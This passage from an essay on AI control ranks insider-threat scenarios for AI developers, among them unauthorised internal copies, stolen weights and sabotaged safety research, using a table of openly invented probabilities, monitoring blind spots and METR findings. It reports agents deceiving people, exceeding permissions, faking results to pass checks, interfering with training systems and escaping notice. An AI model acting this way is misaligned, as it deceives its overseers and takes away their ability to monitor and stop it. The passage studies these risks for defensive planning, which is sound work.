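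thezvi doubts the third step for another reason. Anthropic's staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour, such as agents cheating to finish a task, and the signs of something worse might look much the same. An alert that everyone takes for the usual nuisance does the company little good. OpenAI's staff made roughly this mistake with the alert they received in June.

Anthropic applies the four steps to harm that people can reverse. If an agent spoils experiments, the company can repeat them once it catches the agent, even if that takes until the tenth attempt. But if an agent steals the model weights on its third attempt, catching it on the fourth won't recover them. When harm can't be reversed, the assessor needs the probability of detecting the agent before its first success.

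### A worked ranking

All the numbers in this table are invented to show the method. They cover three of the eight scenarios. Each scenario's score is the chance that it goes unnoticed multiplied by the chance that it then leads to a catastrophe.

| Scenario | Actions needed | Chance of noticing each | Chance that all go unnoticed | Chance of catastrophe if unnoticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
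| Sabotaged safety research | 200 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Unauthorised internal copy | 5 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.077 |
| Stolen weights | 5 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.034 |

The internal copy ranks first and the other two scenarios tie. But if the chance of noticing each step of the theft is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the score for stolen weights rises to 0.155, twice that of the internal copy.

Both values are defensible, and which one the assessor writes down depends on the template. An assessor thinking of external attackers imagines a foreign intelligence service that has spent years learning to move data out of networks quietly, and guesses 0.05. An assessor thinking of insiders imagines the company's own agent sending an enormous file through a connection that the company measures, and guesses 0.3. Because these are different scenarios, a careful assessor would use one row for hackers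 who steal the weights and another for a model that copies itself out.

The template also affects how many actions the assessor counts. If he pictures the agent as an outsider working through a restricted interface, he may think it needs 40 actions to start an internal copy, because it would have to gain permissions first. The internal copy's score then falls to 0.013, which moves it from first place to last. If the agent has a researcher's permissions, the company will have ranked its most serious problem last.

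Sabotage couldn't score above 0.05, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe, even if nobody noticed it. It would rank above the internal copy only if that chance were above about 12%. An assessor deciding whether sabotage belongs at the top should therefore spend less time on how well an agent could hide it and more on what would happen if the company released a model that its own research wrongly showed to be safe.

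A shared blind spot changes the order again. With a 10% chance that every check fails together, the scores become 0.035 for sabotage, 0.080 for the internal copy and 0.050 for stolen weights. The score for stolen weights rises most because the checks had been reducing it the most. The blind spot also limits the benefit of better monitoring. Making the monitors ten times as likely to notice each act of sabotage would cut the sabotage score by a factor of 38 if the checks were independent, but only by a factor of six with the blind spot.

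The scores assume that somebody has already made an attempt, so they leave out how likely an attempt is. Anthropic's method includes likelihood by multiplying the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts that this is true by definition but doesn't see how anyone could measure the terms. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a probability, but a weaker one to ranking scenarios, which only requires judging that one attempt is, say, three times as likely as another. If agents were three times as likely to sabotage research as to copy themselves, sabotage would rank first, at about 0.10.

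METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Agents that fake an experimental result to pass a check are therefore more familiar than agents that set out to run copies of themselves. But faking results would probably be less dangerous than planning to mislead the company about safety. An agent might also start an unauthorised copy just to get more computing power for its task.

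### What agents could do in early 2026

The most direct study of rogue deployments so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defined as agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. (This differs slightly from Shlegeris's definition, which depends on missing safety measures.)

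METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. It later wrote that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were good at engineering work whose results are easy to check, and noticeably worse at stealth, strategy and predicting an opponent.

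In the worked table, these findings would leave the chance of starting an internal copy high and reduce the chance that the copy then causes a catastrophe. They would also raise the chance of noticing sabotage, which depends on stealth. But they cover only 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. An assessor who uses these findings in a ranking should set a date after which to stop relying on them.

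METR also disclosed limits to the study. Any company could have left partway through without the public knowing, and companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to those conclusions. These limits would tend to hide bad news more than good, so the findings are better read as a minimum estimate of the risk.

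An agent that can't survive an investigation is still dangerous if nobody investigates. In the Trellix survey, security chiefs said their companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. A small internal copy could take thousands of actions in one hour, so it might move somewhere more permanent before the response began.

### Human insider statistics

Assessors who want firmer numbers may turn to surveys of human insiders. The most quoted, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), covered 354 organisations and was sponsored by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software. It attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. TechTarget's article on AI agents, *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, cites these figures and describes the last group as "compromised or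 manipulated users".

The figures don't justify assuming that about a quarter of harmful incidents involving agents will be malicious, or ranking misalignment on that basis. They are shares of incidents, so they don't show how many employees never caused one. The study also can't show how common serious insider incidents are elsewhere, because every organisation in it had already had at least one.

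The categories don't match either. Ponemon includes outsiders who steal an employee's password, but they are external attackers under the access test. If we exclude them, negligence accounts for about two-thirds of the incidents and malice for one-third. Neither label clearly fits an agent that obeys a dishonest founder, or one that breaks into another company to pass a test.

Averages over people are also a poor guide to copies of one model. The 27% comes from thousands of employees with different characters and troubles, and next year's employees will probably be much like this year's. A company whose agents all run on one model might have no deliberate harm for a year, then a great deal after an update. Its figure could be close to zero or close to 100%, and an average from other companies' staff wouldn't show which.

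The surveys also don't measure catastrophes. In Ponemon's study, the average negligent incident cost $747,107 and the average malicious one $742,125. Negligence causes greater ordinary losses in total because it is more common. But a ranking of catastrophes depends on rare incidents that cost thousands of times as much, which an average hides. The worst malicious incidents may also be missing from the data, since Ponemon says malicious insiders are harder to detect than external attackers.

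Newer surveys count AI separately. In the Trellix survey, carelessness by employees and other trusted people caused 43% of insider incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same groups caused 29%, and AI or other autonomous systems caused 28%. At 95% of the companies, an AI system was linked to at least one incident. These figures help only a little because they don't divide the AI incidents into mistakes, misalignment and subversion, or show how many were serious. Trellix and Ponemon asked different organisations different questions, so the gap between Ponemon's 53% and Trellix's 43% isn't evidence that AI is replacing human carelessness.

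Figures on human insiders are still useful because an employee who skips the safety steps can also start a rogue internal deployment. If carelessness causes over half of insider incidents, a developer should expect its own staff to start some unmonitored copies of its models, whatever it believes about those models.

### Which team owns each scenario

A company can rank a scenario first and still do nothing about it if every team thinks another team is responsible. Companies usually make safety researchers responsible for the behaviour of approved models, and security staff responsible for break-ins and theft. The table applies that division to six of the scenarios. The entries are inferences from how the scenarios unfold, and responsibilities vary between companies.

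| Scenario | Who would usually own it | What could go wrong with that |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Security | Little, since theft is what the team expects |
| Unauthorised internal copy | Unclear | Security sees a valid account on company machines, and the safety monitors never see the copy |
| Sabotaged safety research | Safety researchers | They would be judging the problem from their own spoiled results |
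| Flawed successor | The team that trains models | Safety researchers may see only the finished model |
| Subverted agent | Security at the company that uses the agent | The hostile text arrives in an ordinary document, through no security breach |
| Attack on a third party | Nobody, until the third party complains | The victim isn't part of the company's own risk assessment |

The unauthorised internal copy came first in the worked ranking, and it is also the scenario where it is least clear who is responsible. The people who run the computing cluster may be the most likely to notice it, because they can see which jobs are using the chips. But they belong to neither team, and they are usually concerned with whether the machines are busy.

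Shlegeris thinks safety researchers should take responsibility for rogue deployments too. This suits the scheming model he has in mind, since they know most about what such a model might try. But they don't usually control accounts, networks or the cluster. It may work better if safety researchers write the scenarios and test the defences, while security staff run the controls and have the authority to stop a job. The teams would then need a shared list of scenarios and one person who decides when they disagree.

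thezvi thinks the trouble starts further back, in the separation between the people who make models more capable and the people who make them safe. In the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents interfered with the company's training systems while they were trying to finish tasks. No one had to aim at safety research for the damage to reach it. He also rejects the opposite extreme. Elon Musk had said that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, and thezvi thinks a company needs such a department as well as the help of everyone else.

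OpenAI failed to act on its agents' message board in May because of a gap between teams. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Greg Casar cites that failure and asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner Irregular saw unusual activity in their own test environments before 23 July. He had asked before, and writes that the company's reply did not address the question. For an assessor, it is more useful to ask internally whom a member of the testing team would tell if they saw strange network traffic, and whether that person could stop the test.

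In companies that use AI but don't build it, responsibility tends to fall on the chief of security. In the Trellix survey, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69% worried about their own legal liability. But an agent using a borrowed account may make decisions that no person approved, which leaves it unclear who should be held responsible for the result. Security chiefs also don't control all the defences. The most common obstacle to detecting incidents, named by 46%, was legal, privacy and compliance limits on monitoring. The company's lawyers therefore help determine the chance of detecting an incident, and they should know that any ranking of the scenarios depends on that chance.

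TechTarget reports a case described by Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast, in which an employee built an agent to gather research material and gave it his own login. The agent copied the organisation's entire document store to an outside storage account. When the employee left, nobody disabled the login, so the agent kept working. Security tools eventually caught it because it made more requests than a person could. Human resources knew that the employee had gone and IT knew that the account was active, but neither had a record that an agent was using it. A register that names an owner for every agent, and requires a new owner before the old one leaves, would have closed that gap at very little cost.
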